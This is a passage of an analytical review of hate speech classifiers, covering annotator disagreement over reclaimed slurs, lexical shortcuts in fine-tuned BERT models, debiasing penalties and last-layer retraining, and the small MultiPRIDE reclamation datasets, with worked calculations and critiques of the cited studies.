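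Annotators' ratings also vary with their own beliefs. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) compared toxicity ratings with annotators' answers to a questionnaire. According to the summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts were closer to these annotators' ratings than to those of others.

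### Measuring agreement

In HateDay, all three annotators chose the same label for 93.4% of the tweets. This is weak evidence that the hateful labels are reliable, because most tweets are plainly neutral, and annotators who labelled almost everything neutral would also agree most of the time. The tweets on which at least one annotator disagreed outnumber the hateful ones by about nine to one.

Krippendorff's alpha takes chance agreement into account:

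alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement is how often two labels for the same post differ. Expected disagreement is how often they would differ if someone shuffled all the labels among the posts.

Suppose two annotators each call 10 of 1,000 posts hateful, and five of these are the same posts. They disagree on ten posts, or 1%. Since 1% of all labels are "hateful", they would disagree by chance on 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2%, of the posts. Alpha is therefore about 0.5, even though the annotators agree on 99% of the posts. If half of all labels were "hateful", chance disagreement would be 50%, and agreement on only 75% of the posts would give the same alpha. A negative alpha means that annotators agreed less often than chance would predict.

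Alpha depends heavily on the task. Tonneau and colleagues gave their annotators strict definitions and had them practise on batches of 100 posts until alpha reached 0.7. In the datasets that Wong compared, alpha was 0.67 for the YouTube comments, labelled by members of LGBTQ+ communities, and 0.15 for the tweets collected by keyword, labelled by crowd workers. The posts and categories also differed, so the gap doesn't show how much the annotators' background contributed.

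### Three slurs and 21 annotators

Chance and colleagues collected about 12,000 posts from X containing the f-slur, the b-word or the n-word, and added examples from existing datasets. From these they chose 100 posts for each word that an automatic classifier rated either highly toxic or not toxic. The 21 annotators belonged to the communities concerned. Six labelled the f-slur posts, nine the b-word posts and six the n-word posts. The researchers gave them definitions but no training, and deliberately asked them to judge the posts from their own experience.

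For each post, annotators first imagined an in-group author and said what kind of reclamation they saw, if any. They then said whether the use was derogatory, this time without assuming anything about the author, whom the slur was aimed at, and in what context the writer used it, such as quotation or sarcasm. Finally, they answered the reporting question for an in-group author and again for an out-group author. Alpha was low for every question:

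| Question | f-slur | b-word | n-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of reclamation | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Derogatory or not | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Target of the slur | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Main context | 0.13 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| Second context (optional) | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Report if in-group | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report if out-group | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

Annotators disagreed about individual posts, but overall they would have reported 29% of f-slur posts by in-group authors and 56% of those by out-group authors. For the n-word, the figures were 24% and 54%. The gap was smaller for the b-word, at 41% and 56%. Chance and colleagues treated this word as an exception because of a plot of individual posts, where the gap is hard to see.

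When the n-word was used by an out-group author, annotators answered "yes" and "no" almost equally often, but they agreed on which posts to report no more than they would by chance. Perhaps some objected to nearly every use by an outsider and others to very few, in which case the answer would depend mostly on the annotator and only slightly on the post.

To find out which features were associated with a decision to report, Chance and colleagues trained XGBoost, a program that builds many small decision trees, on the answers. They entered each post twice, once for each assumption about the author. The trees used the author's group most often, but whether the annotator considered the use derogatory and whether the author aimed the slur at himself or herself were also prominent. Derogatory use presumably made a report more likely and self-reference made it less likely, but the counts show only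 how often the trees used a feature, not in which direction it pushed the decision.

Another analysis examined when annotators changed their decision based on who they assumed had written the post. For the f-slur, a change was 42 percentage points more likely if the annotator saw pride reclamation than if they saw no reclamation. The difference was 17 points for the b-word and 12 for the n-word. For the n-word, a change was also 56 points more likely for a quotation than for a discussion of identity. Chance and colleagues say the samples are too small for statistically significant results, although their table marks several of these effects as significant.

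### How far Perspective was from the annotators

Chance and colleagues then compared the annotators' answers with Perspective's "identity attack" scores. For each post, they took the share of annotators who would report it, subtracted the score and ignored the sign. The average gaps were:

| Posts | In-group author assumed | Out-group author assumed |
|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |
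| f-slur | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| All | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Annotators answered twice for each post, once for an in-group author and once for an out-group author. Perspective gives only one score because it has no information about the author. Overall, its scores were closer to the annotators' answers for out-group authors, especially for the n-word, where no post scored below 0.40. For the b-word post "I'm a big black [b-word] and I love it!", Perspective's score was 0.55 higher than the share of annotators who would have reported it if the author were in-group.

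The small gap of 0.14 for the n-word isn't good evidence that Perspective can recognise which uses of the word annotators would report from an outsider. Suppose six annotators each have a 54% chance of reporting a post, whatever its content. A program that ignored the text and always gave a score of 0.54 would then have an average gap of about 0.16, only slightly worse than Perspective's. The large gap for in-group authors is more informative, because it shows that the scores were far too high by these annotators' standards. The comparison also treats Perspective's score as the probability that a person would report a post, although "identity attack" and "report as hate speech" are different questions.

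With so few annotators, all these figures are uncertain. When six people label a post, one changed answer moves the share by 17 percentage points. Chance and colleagues recruited through networks for Black people, queer people and women who work in AI. Of the 54 people who filled in the screening form, 21 finished the task. The researchers don't claim that the annotators represent their communities. Because the posts were selected by toxicity score, the reporting rates don't apply to ordinary uses of the three words.

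The low alpha values are harder to attribute to the sample alone, since a group with similar education and interests might agree more than the wider public. The lack of training probably lowered agreement, and some questions didn't fit the posts. In one post, for example, the b-word referred to a dog. Annotators left 12% of the required b-word answers blank.

Interviews with seven of the annotators suggest another reason for disagreement. A trans interviewee had not reclaimed the f-slur and thought it belonged mainly to cisgender gay men, but the study had recruited annotators for the f-slur from the whole LGBTQ+ community. Two annotators could therefore have different people in mind when they imagined an "in-group author".

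### Who disagrees about what

In a larger study, *Not Just Who or What*, Hoeken, Alaçam and colleagues (2025) separated the influence of the annotator from that of the word. They analysed HateWiC, a dataset of about 4,000 sentences in which annotators judged whether a particular word was hateful. Three people labelled each sentence, and each of the 48 annotators labelled 250. Agreement between annotators, measured by alpha, was 0.45.

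Hoeken and colleagues found that individual annotators disagreed with the majority between 7% and 32% of the time. Rates differed much less between demographic groups. Black annotators disagreed 17% of the time and white annotators 13%, and gender had no significant effect. Recruiting people from the right group may therefore matter less than which individuals join.

Disagreement also varied with the subject of the word. Annotators disagreed with the majority in 19% of judgments on words about politics, 14% on words about ethnicity or nationality, and 13% on words about gender or sexuality. The rate was 11% for the shortest sentences and 16% for the longest, although Hoeken and colleagues had expected short sentences to cause more disagreement because they give fewer clues.

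They mainly conclude that people differ in what they find hateful as well as in how strict they are. For instance, annotators who rarely used the label "hateful" often disagreed with the majority on words about appearance, but not on words about family and social ties. Their evidence is Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1. It was 0.14 for the individual annotator, 0.07 for the subject of the word and 0.29 for the two combined.

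The increase is less impressive than it looks, because Cramér's V tends to rise with the number of categories. Combining annotators with subjects produces about 600 categories, which by a rough calculation would give a value of about 0.23 by chance alone. The separate effects of annotator and subject would raise it to about 0.27, close to the reported figure. The conclusion is plausible, but these numbers support it only weakly. It also may not apply to slurs, since only about a tenth of the judgments concerned words about ethnicity, nationality, gender or sexuality.

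### One label, two labels or all of them

Developers have to turn the annotators' answers into labels for training a classifier. For example, six annotators might judge a post containing a reclaimed slur. Two would report it if its author belonged to the group the slur targets, and five would report it if the author did not.

Developers usually choose the label by majority vote. If they pool the 12 answers here, seven are in favour of reporting, so the post is labelled "hateful". Majority labels are simple, filter out occasional careless answers, and suit a platform that must either remove a post or leave it up. They work best when everyone applies the same written rule, as in HateDay. But here the pooled label does not show that most annotators would leave the post up if an in-group member had written it.

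Some teams worry more about missed hate and label a post hateful if even one annotator objects. Perspective's scores are closer to these labels than to majority-vote labels, at least for two of the three slurs. For n-word posts with an assumed in-group author, Chance and colleagues measured a distance of 0.27 between Perspective's scores and the single-objection labels, compared with 0.74 for the majority labels. A platform that removes posts with high scores could therefore take down many that most of these annotators would accept from an in-group author.

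With separate labels for each assumed author, the imaginary post would be labelled "harmless" from an insider and "hateful" from an outsider. This reflects how people judge reclaimed slurs and lets researchers measure errors for each group. But a classifier that receives only the text can't be used to determine which of the two labels applies. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities to solve this, because it would support surveillance. Separate labels also don't remove disagreement between annotators, since alpha remained at or below 0.25 for both reporting questions.

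A third option is to keep the full distribution of answers. During training, the classifier then aims for the share of annotators who would report the post. If that share is q and the classifier's probability is p, the usual loss, which training tries to minimise, is

loss = −[q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

The loss is lowest when p, the classifier's predicted probability that a post is hateful, equals q, the share of annotators who labelled it hateful. With an in-group author, q for the imaginary post is 2/6, so training moves p towards 0.33. A majority label would set q to 0, and training would then move p towards 0. Keeping the share lets a platform send disputed posts to human moderators, and it preserves the views of a smaller group of annotators when a larger group disagrees.

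The main objection is that the share may be unreliable. With six annotators, an estimate of 0.33 has a standard error of about 0.19, and it depends on who took part. An even split is also ambiguous if annotators aren't told whom to imagine as the author. They may disagree about the post, or half of them may have pictured an insider and half an outsider. Asking them to judge the post once for each kind of author, and keeping the two distributions separate, would distinguish these cases but require twice as many answers.

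Classifiers also have trouble learning such disagreement. Hoeken and colleagues gave ModernBERT, a 2024 successor to BERT, each annotator's identity number and trained it to predict that person's labels. Even in the version that came closest to human disagreement, the simulated annotators agreed with each other more than the real ones did, with an alpha of about 0.72 compared with 0.45. Adding the identity number raised that version's accuracy only from 67% to 68%.

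Despite these problems, it makes sense to store each annotator's answer along with the author they were asked to imagine. Developers can calculate a majority label from these records, but they can't recover the individual answers from the majority label alone.

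## Fine-tuning: how a word becomes a signal for hate

Fine-tuning on the labelled posts determines how much the classifier relies on a term and how much on the words around it. The term is often the easiest cue to learn, so the classifier can develop a lexical shortcut, meaning that it relies on the presence of a word even though the label depends on how the word is used.

### How much of the loss one word removes

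Suppose 1,000 training posts contain a certain term and 900 of them are hateful, a share that keyword sampling can easily produce. The last layer starts with small random weights, so at first the classifier gives every post a probability of hate near 0.5. The average loss is then −ln(0.5), or 0.693. Now suppose the classifier learns only that the term tends to appear in hateful posts, and gives all 1,000 posts a probability of 0.9. The average loss becomes

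−[0.9 × ln(0.9) + 0.1 × ln(0.1)] = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325

So far, the loss has fallen by 53% without the classifier using any context. It classifies 90% of these posts correctly, but it flags all 100 harmless ones.

If 900 of 1,000 posts are hateful and the classifier gives every post the same probability of being hateful, the loss is lowest at 0.9. For each post, training changes the score in proportion to the label (1 for hateful, 0 for harmless) minus the predicted probability. At 0.5, the hateful posts together raise the score by 900 × 0.5 = 450 units, and the harmless posts lower it by 100 × 0.5 = 50. At 0.9, the increase and the decrease are both 90 units, so they cancel out. Once the probability reaches 0.9, the loss can fall further only if the classifier gives different probabilities to different posts.

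Recognising the 100 harmless posts could still reduce the loss a lot, since they account for 0.230 of the remaining average of 0.325, or 71%. If a single cue marked all of them, fine-tuning would probably pick it up quickly. But harmless uses vary widely. One writer describes herself, another quotes an insult, and another reports on a court case. Suppose five of the 100 posts share a phrase that no hateful post contains. Learning that phrase lowers the average loss by at most 0.012, about a thirtieth of the reduction from learning the term itself. A model with 110 million weights can also reduce the loss by memorising individual harmless posts, which doesn't help it classify new ones.

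A classifier can use context and still flag self-referential posts. Let s be the score for "hate" minus the score for "not hate". A probability of 0.5 for "hate" corresponds to s = 0, and 0.9 corresponds to s = ln(9), or about 2.2. Suppose the classifier flags posts at 0.5 or above. If the term sets s to 2.2, the surrounding words have to lower it by more than 2.2 to prevent a flag. Words such as "I'm" and "love" might lower it by 1.8. The probability would then fall from 0.9 to 0.6, and the classifier would still flag the post.

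A classifier learns many cues at once, but experiments support the idea that it learns the easy ones first. *Less Learn Shortcut* (2022) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and a similar model called ERNIE to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. Some training examples contained words that correlated with one of the labels. When these examples came last in each round of training, the loss fell faster once the models reached them. The models also tended to predict the label that a word had correlated with in training.

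*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a second experiment, in which classifiers built on small artificial networks could predict a label from an easy feature or a hard one. When both features predicted the label well, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one, even though the underlying network had learned both.

### What BERT represents and what the classifier uses

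Pretraining partly determines how easily a model learns a cue. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) summarises a 2021 finding by Charles Lovering and colleagues that two things predict a feature's influence on a fine-tuned model. One is how easily the feature can be read from the model's vectors after pretraining, and the other is how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data contain. BERT's vectors represent both a word's presence, which is very easy to read, and its sense, which is harder.

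In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) plotted BERT's vectors for the same word in 1,000 Wikipedia sentences. For "die", the vectors formed separate clusters for three meanings. To test how well the vectors identify senses, the researchers averaged the vectors for each sense in a labelled collection, then gave each new occurrence of a word the sense with the nearest average. This method reached an F1 of 71.1%, compared with 64.8% for always guessing a word's most common sense. *Does BERT Make Any Sense?* (2019) also found clear clusters for some senses in BERT's vectors, and less separation in the vectors of two other models, ELMo and Flair.

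Closely related senses are harder for BERT to separate. *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (2021) grouped BERT's vectors for words with several related meanings. The groups matched the meanings well for words that name both an animal and its meat, but were consistently wrong for words that name both a container and its contents. The reclaimed and hateful uses of a slur refer to the same people, so they are probably harder to separate than the meanings of "die", though none of these studies tested this.

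Even if the vector for "queer" encodes how the writer uses the word, that information affects the label only if it reaches C, the one vector the last layer receives. The last layer must then weight it heavily enough to offset the signal from the word's presence.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested whether the last layer makes full use of what C contains. They fine-tuned BERT on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity and for mentions of eight identities, such as Muslim, Black or LGBT. They then replaced the last layer and trained only the new one, using data in which toxic and harmless comments about each identity were equally common. Any improvement had to come from information already in C.

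The test comments were divided into 16 groups, one for the toxic and one for the harmless comments about each identity, and the classifiers were scored by their accuracy on the worst group. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised this score from 55.6% to 70.1%, so BERT's vectors contained useful information that the original last layer had underweighted. But average accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%. The higher score doesn't necessarily mean fewer false alarms either, because the worst group can be one of the toxic ones. Toxic comments were much more common in the balanced data than in the original data, so the new layer may simply have labelled more comments toxic. It still misclassified 30% of the worst group, perhaps because the vectors lacked the information needed or because some labels were mistaken.

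### Two forums and 12,500 news articles

*Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known study of the shortcut in hate speech classifiers. Its first dataset contained 24,353 training posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, and 2,027 of them (8%) were hateful. The posts were a random sample of the network, so keyword sampling can't explain any association between identity terms and hate in them. The second dataset contained 7,896 training sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, of which 1,059 (13%) were hateful.

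Because hateful posts were the minority, Kennedy and colleagues multiplied the loss on them by ten for Gab and by eight for Stormfront. Developers often do this to stop a classifier from labeling every post harmless, but it also makes the classifier more likely to use a single word as a shortcut. Suppose a word occurs in 1,000 Gab posts, of which 100 are hateful. With the extra weight, those 100 count as 1,000 hateful posts against 900 harmless ones. A classifier that relied on the word alone would give every post containing it a 1,000/1,900, or 0.53, probability of being hateful, and flag them all. For this to happen, the word would only have to appear in a slightly larger share of hateful posts than of harmless ones.

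The researchers first trained a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, on the Gab posts. They picked 25 identity terms from its most heavily weighted words, including "gay", "muslim", "black", "woman" and "white". They then collected 12,500 New York Times articles that contained these terms in equal proportions. They assumed the articles contained no hate speech except in quotations, so they counted every flag as a false alarm. For Stormfront, they used 5,000 articles and only ten of the terms.

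One article that BERT wrongly flagged said "the most threatening kind of ethnic hatred" for many Africans was "black against black". The table shows the share of articles that each model correctly left unflagged, before and after the researchers deleted the identity terms from both the training posts and the articles. The ± figures are standard deviations over ten runs.

| Training data | Model | Terms in place | Terms deleted |
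|---|---|---|---|
| Gab | Bag of words | 75.6% | 89.7% |
| Gab | BERT | 77.8% ± 4.8 | 89.8% ± 3.8 |
| Stormfront | Bag of words | 66.8% | 81.3% |
| Stormfront | BERT | 92.3% ± 4.1 | 92.5% ± 3.4 |

After training on Gab, BERT did little better than a bag-of-words model, which can't use word order. Deleting the 25 identity terms cut BERT's false alarms from 22% of the articles to 10%, so more than half of the false alarms seem to have depended on those terms. After training on Stormfront, BERT did far better than the bag-of-words model, and deleting the terms made almost no difference. BERT can therefore learn to handle identity terms without a shortcut, but whether it does depends on the training data.

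It is less clear why the Stormfront data was better in this respect. The toy calculation suggests that the terms were weaker evidence of hate there, perhaps because forum members use them constantly, including in sentences that aren't hateful. But the bag-of-words model trained on Stormfront flagged a third of the articles, and deleting the terms helped it a lot, so the terms must have predicted hate to some extent in that dataset too. BERT still didn't rely on them.

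Alternatively, the Stormfront classifier may have rarely flagged text unlike its training data, whether hateful or not. Its F1 of 53.8% on Gab posts, close to its 55.4% on Stormfront sentences, makes this less likely. However, 23% of the Gab test set was hateful, compared with 12% of the Stormfront test set, and a higher share of hate makes a high F1 easier to reach. The classifier could also have responded to a newspaper's formal style.

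### Measuring how much a word matters

A bag-of-words model stores one weight per word, which researchers can simply read off. BERT has no such list, so Kennedy and colleagues used a method called Sampling and Occlusion. It hides a word and measures how much the classifier's score changes:

φ(w) = average of [s(x) − s(x without w)]

Here x is the post, w is the word, and s is the score for "hate" minus the score for "not hate". Hiding "black" in a single post would measure the effect of "black" together with the words around it, so the method uses a language model to replace the neighbouring words with other plausible ones, hides the word in each version, and averages the changes in s. If φ for "muslim" is 2.2, the word raises s by 2.2 on average, enough to move the probability of hate from 0.5 to 0.9.

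*Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) distinguishes necessity from sufficiency. A word is necessary for a "hate" label if changing it removes the label, and sufficient if the label stays when everything else changes. High necessity isn't a fault in itself, since even a good classifier might need the word "Muslims" to recognise an attack on Muslims. High sufficiency is more worrying, and the study predicted that classifiers with high sufficiency for identity terms would make more mistakes on neutral and positive sentences. Because φ averages over different contexts, it comes closer to measuring sufficiency than necessity.

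Kennedy and colleagues ranked words by their average φ on the Gab test posts. Several slurs were near the top, with the "-er" form of the n-word first, but the top 20 also included "jews", "muslim", "mexican", "mosques" and "homosexuality". Stranger entries were "nihon" (a name for Japan), "niro" and "nitrous", which begin with the same two letters as the n-word. These harmless words may have shared a token with the slur when BERT split them up.

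### Penalising the shortcut

If reliance on identity terms causes the false alarms, forcing the classifier to rely on them less should reduce them. Kennedy and colleagues added a penalty to the loss that grows with the importance of each identity term in a post:

total loss = ordinary loss + α × sum of φ(w)² over the identity terms in the post

The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. In the toy case, a classifier given only the word would learn a probability of 0.9 without a penalty, about 0.72 with α = 0.1, and about 0.54 with α = 1. With α = 1, the surrounding words would have to lower s by only about 0.2 instead of 2.2 to prevent a flag. Because the penalty also limits how much the word alone can reduce the ordinary loss, context can reduce it more during training.

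Deleting the terms is simpler, but then the classifier can't use them even where they help. "They should all be deported" is harder to recognise as hate without the word that identifies the group. The penalty acts on a word's average effect across contexts, so in principle the word can still count towards hate in an attack and against it in a self-description.

| Version of BERT | F1 on Gab | Articles unflagged (Gab) | F1 on Stormfront | Articles unflagged (Stormfront) |
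|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% ± 3.1 | 77.8% ± 4.8 | 55.4% ± 2.9 | 92.3% ± 4.1 |
| Terms deleted | 63.4% ± 3.1 | 89.8% ± 3.8 | 54.6% ± 1.7 | 92.5% ± 3.4 |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5% ± 1.3 | 83.2% ± 5.0 | 55.6% ± 1.1 | 93.9% ± 3.6 |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 66.7% ± 2.5 | 90.1% ± 2.6 | 55.0% ± 1.1 | 95.4% ± 2.0 |

On Gab, the strong penalty reduced false alarms as much as deletion did, but its F1 was about three points higher. Most of this advantage came from recall, which was 69% with the penalty and 60% with deletion. The weak penalty had the best F1, but its lead of 1.6 points over ordinary BERT could easily be due to chance, given how much the runs varied. It also removed only about a quarter of the false alarms. On Stormfront, where BERT had barely relied on the terms, all four versions had similar F1 scores.

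Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated the experiment with the original code and got lower scores on Gab. Ordinary BERT left 70.5% of the articles unflagged, compared with 84.4% with deletion and 74.6% with the weak penalty (standard deviation 5.7 points). They say they could not confirm that the penalty improves recall compared with deletion, but in their results recall was 66% with the penalty and 56% with deletion, a gap about as large as the original one. They may have considered the claim unconfirmed because their scores were lower overall.

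They count the Stormfront results as reproduced, which is generous given that the strong penalty left 90.9% of the articles unflagged in their runs, slightly fewer than ordinary BERT's 91.9%. They also lacked the time to repeat the penalty runs as often as they wanted. Deletion reduces false alarms more reliably than the penalty does, but it misses more hate.

### Does the correction confirm the diagnosis?

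The results support the first part of the diagnosis. On Gab, both studies found that hiding the identity terms from the classifier greatly reduced false alarms, so the terms helped cause the errors and were not just common in the articles. There were other causes too. In the original experiment, BERT still flagged about a tenth of the articles after the researchers removed all 25 terms, perhaps because of related words or violent subjects.

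There is less evidence that the penalty makes the classifier use context properly. Kennedy and colleagues point out that "muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking of important words, while "poisoned" rose 357 places and "blamed" rose 294. The fall was expected because the penalty directly reduces the measure used for the ranking. The rises are more informative, but "poisoned" is also a single word that could appear in a news report about a poisoning. The classifier may have partly replaced one set of shortcuts with another.

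The better evidence is that F1 held up on Gab while false alarms fell. A classifier that just flagged fewer posts would normally have lost recall, but recall stayed at about 69%. Kennedy and colleagues describe the result as sensitivity to context "to a degree". Their example is a post defending Donald Trump's insult to Haiti, El Salvador and African countries. A classifier could recognise the post as hateful only by connecting two sentences.

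News articles also test only part of the problem. Reporters mostly write about groups in the third person, so the articles test whether a classifier wrongly flags "gay" in a report about a court case, but barely test phrases like "as a gay man". The articles seldom contain slurs, and the list of 25 terms contains none. After the penalty, the "-er" form of the n-word was still the most important word on Gab, and a short form of the f-slur had risen 35 places to second. A classifier corrected in this way might handle "Muslim" much better but still flag every reclaimed slur.

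### Associations from pretraining and from annotators

Errors on slurs may be harder to correct because BERT already associates slurs with hostility before fine-tuning. Hoeken, Zarrieß and Alaçam (2023), in *Identifying Slurs and Lexical Hate Speech via Light-Weight Dimension Projection*, tested for this association in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, without fine-tuning it. They paired each of 15 slurs with a neutral term for the same group and averaged each term's vectors over ten Reddit comments. They then subtracted each neutral term's vector from that of its paired slur and averaged the 15 differences to get a "hate" direction, along which slurs should score above zero and neutral terms below.

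This direction classified new slurs and neutral terms with about 90% accuracy, and nouns for people in a separate set of labelled posts with 77% accuracy. Building the direction from comments across Reddit or from a forum for Donald Trump's supporters made little difference. A classifier's last layer could therefore use a signal for slurs that pretraining already created, and a few hateful training posts would strengthen that signal.

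Hoeken and colleagues take the result to confirm that a slur's meaning is stable across contexts. The experiment is a weak test of that claim, because averaging a slur's vectors over ten comments removes most of the differences between them. They did not test in-group use of the n-word, which they suggest for future work. Context also matters in one of their own examples. The method scored "fruit" as hateful in posts that used it as an insult for gay people, so the surrounding words must have shifted its vector. But *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes* (2022) warns that associations from pretraining can outweigh how a text uses a word.

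Annotators' stereotypes are another possible source of error. The toy calculation assumes correct labels, but Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, found that labels vary with what annotators think of a group. They asked 857 American adults to rate eight groups, including Muslims, women and gay people, on traits such as friendliness and intelligence, and then to label 56 Gab posts about them. For each extra point of perceived competence on an eight-point scale, participants labelled about 3% more of the posts about that group as hateful. They also disagreed more with other participants over posts about groups they considered less competent.

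The effect is small, and the researchers chose posts on which earlier annotators had disagreed. It also doesn't directly explain false alarms, since annotators who have a low opinion of a group would label fewer posts about it hateful. But in another study, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues found that a classifier's errors were associated with stereotypes in ordinary language. So training on equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts for every term might not remove the bias completely.

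### Later studies of how classifiers decide

The last layer normally uses all 768 numbers in C, which makes it hard to interpret. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) replaced this layer in Toxic-BERT, a classifier for toxic comments, with one that uses only a few of the numbers. Many of the words most closely linked to the five most influential numbers were identity terms. In a version of Toxic-BERT trained to be less biased, identity terms were instead common among the evidence that a comment was not toxic.

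A classifier like the second one could miss an attack because the attack names a group. That would also be a lexical shortcut, but with the group's name counting as evidence against hate. The simplified layer may exaggerate the problem, though. In Toxic-BERT's ordinary last layer, only 7.5% of the words linked to the ten most influential numbers referred to identity groups.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested BERT and RoBERTa on CivilComments without choosing the suspicious words in advance. A language model read comments without their labels and proposed patterns, each written as a short program that checks for it in a comment. Statistical tests narrowed these to ten patterns that were reliably associated with a label. Six involved identity terms, and others included derogatory language and how often the writer used "you". GPT-4o then rewrote comments to remove the patterns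 while keeping the meaning, and a second language model checked the results.

Rewriting comments to remove a pattern lowered the probability of the associated label for all ten patterns in both BERT and RoBERTa, which is evidence that the classifiers used them. The rewrites often removed several patterns together, so the effect of each one alone is probably smaller. In a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time, nine of the ten still affected BERT. Rewriting a comment can also change its tone or emphasis, so the method can't perfectly isolate the effect of a word.

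RoBERTa had more pretraining than BERT and did not rely on three misleading cues that BERT used to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. But on CivilComments, RoBERTa's accuracy on the worst group was slightly lower, at 55.7% compared with BERT's 59.0%. A likely reason is that the association between identity terms and toxicity comes largely from the labelled comments, which were the same for both models.

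Ravuru and Srivastava also repeated the last-layer experiment, balancing the data with the patterns they had discovered automatically. BERT's accuracy on the worst group rose to 71.8% and RoBERTa's to 72.1%, so both models had evidently learned more about the comments than their original last layers used. BERT's average accuracy fell by less than two points, compared with five in the earlier experiment.

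A different correction showed that suppressing identity terms can make BERT miss more toxic comments. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT alongside a simple model given only the suspicious patterns, so that BERT would learn mainly what the simple model could not predict. Compared with training in which the patterns were all insults, including identity terms made BERT wrongly flag fewer harmless comments about each of the eight identities but miss more toxic ones.

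Few of these studies examine reclaimed terms. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) does, and it trained BERT to give more attention to the words that annotators had marked as the reason for their label. In one hateful example, ordinary BERT gave the most attention to "you", "go" and "back", while the retrained version focused on "hate" and "all". The study also examined harmless posts with reclaimed terms that BERT splits into fragments, and suggests that the extra training may help distinguish in-group use from attacks. This evidence consists of individual examples, and a high attention weight doesn't prove that a word determined the label. To show that the method helps with reclaimed terms, researchers would have to count how many harmless posts containing them each version flags.

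## Training on a few hundred examples

The toy calculation for fine-tuning assumed 1,000 training posts with the same term. Datasets of reclaimed slurs can be far smaller. In MultiPRIDE, the 2026 competition on reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs, the training data had 207 reclaimed posts in Italian, 133 in Spanish and 88 in English. Scores fell in the same order, which suggests that the classifiers lacked examples, though this may not be the main reason. Annotators also disagreed most about the English posts, and some Italian slurs have forms that appear only in reclaimed posts.

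Ferrando and colleagues built the dataset from 4,983 Twitter and Reddit posts written between 2020 and 2022. They searched existing collections for slurs and other LGBTQ+ terms, then kept posts that also contained words such as "pride", "rainbow" or "rights". Five native speakers judged whether each post used its LGBTQ+ terms "in a reclaimed way", and the majority decided the label. Teams received 60% of the posts for training, and the organisers tested their classifiers on the rest.

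| | Italian | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training posts | 1,086 | 876 | 1,026 |
| Reclaimed posts in training | 207 (19%) | 133 (15%) | 88 (9%) |
| Test posts | 725 | 585 | 685 |
| Reclaimed posts in the test | 139 | 88 | 59 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

A MultiPRIDE classifier identifies reclaimed uses of slurs, which a hate speech classifier should not flag. It doesn't detect hate, because the label "not reclaimed" covers attacks, quotations and neutral discussion alike. If it misses a reclaimed post, a moderation system relying on it might treat the post like any other use of a slur.

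### Learning from 88 posts

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights after each small batch of posts, often 16 at a time. A batch of 16 English posts contains 1.4 reclaimed ones on average. About 24% of English batches contain none (0.914^16), and the updates from those batches push the classifier only towards "not reclaimed". In Italian, the share is only about 3%.

To compensate, Dang, Vo and Dang (2026), in *NamDang at MultiPride@EVALITA 2026*, gave reclaimed posts more weight in the loss, using a common formula:

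weight of a class = number of posts / (2 × number of posts in that class)

For the English posts alone, this gives a weight of 5.8 to a reclaimed post and 0.55 to any other, so one reclaimed post counts as much as about 11 others. The weighting makes the two classes equally influential, but it adds no new examples of how people reclaim a slur. It also amplifies the effect of any odd or mislabelled reclaimed post.

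In *The Hate Busters at MultiPRIDE*, Ciminelli, Corvino and colleagues report how slowly a model learns the rare class. They fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, on 2,390 posts in all three languages and tested it on 598 others after each pass through the training data. Macro-F1 was 0.461 after the first pass, the same score a classifier would get by labelling every one of those test posts "not reclaimed". It rose to 0.667 after the second pass and 0.740 after the third and final one.

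The score was still rising, so three passes may be too few for a dataset of this size. The organisers' baseline classifiers also had only three. But the loss on the held-out posts rose from 0.513 to 0.540 between the second and third passes. That can happen when a model assigns higher probability to its wrong answers even as it gets more answers right, and further training might have made this worse.

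A small dataset also contains many words that occur in only one class by chance. Suppose 3,000 words each appear in exactly two of the 1,026 English training posts and are unrelated to reclamation. For each word, the probability that both posts are reclaimed is (88/1,026) × (87/1,025), or about 0.7%. About 22 of the words would therefore occur only in reclaimed posts, and together they could appear in as many as 44 of the 88. A classifier that learned these words would do well on its training posts, but the words would not help it classify new ones.

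Dingeo and Viviani (2026), in *DataSummit at MultiPRIDE*, may have run into this problem with the Spanish hashtags. "Orgullo" (pride) was strongly associated with reclaimed posts, but some hashtags with nearly the same meaning, including some that contained "orgullo", were more common in the other posts. They left hashtags out of their classifier because the pattern was inconsistent.

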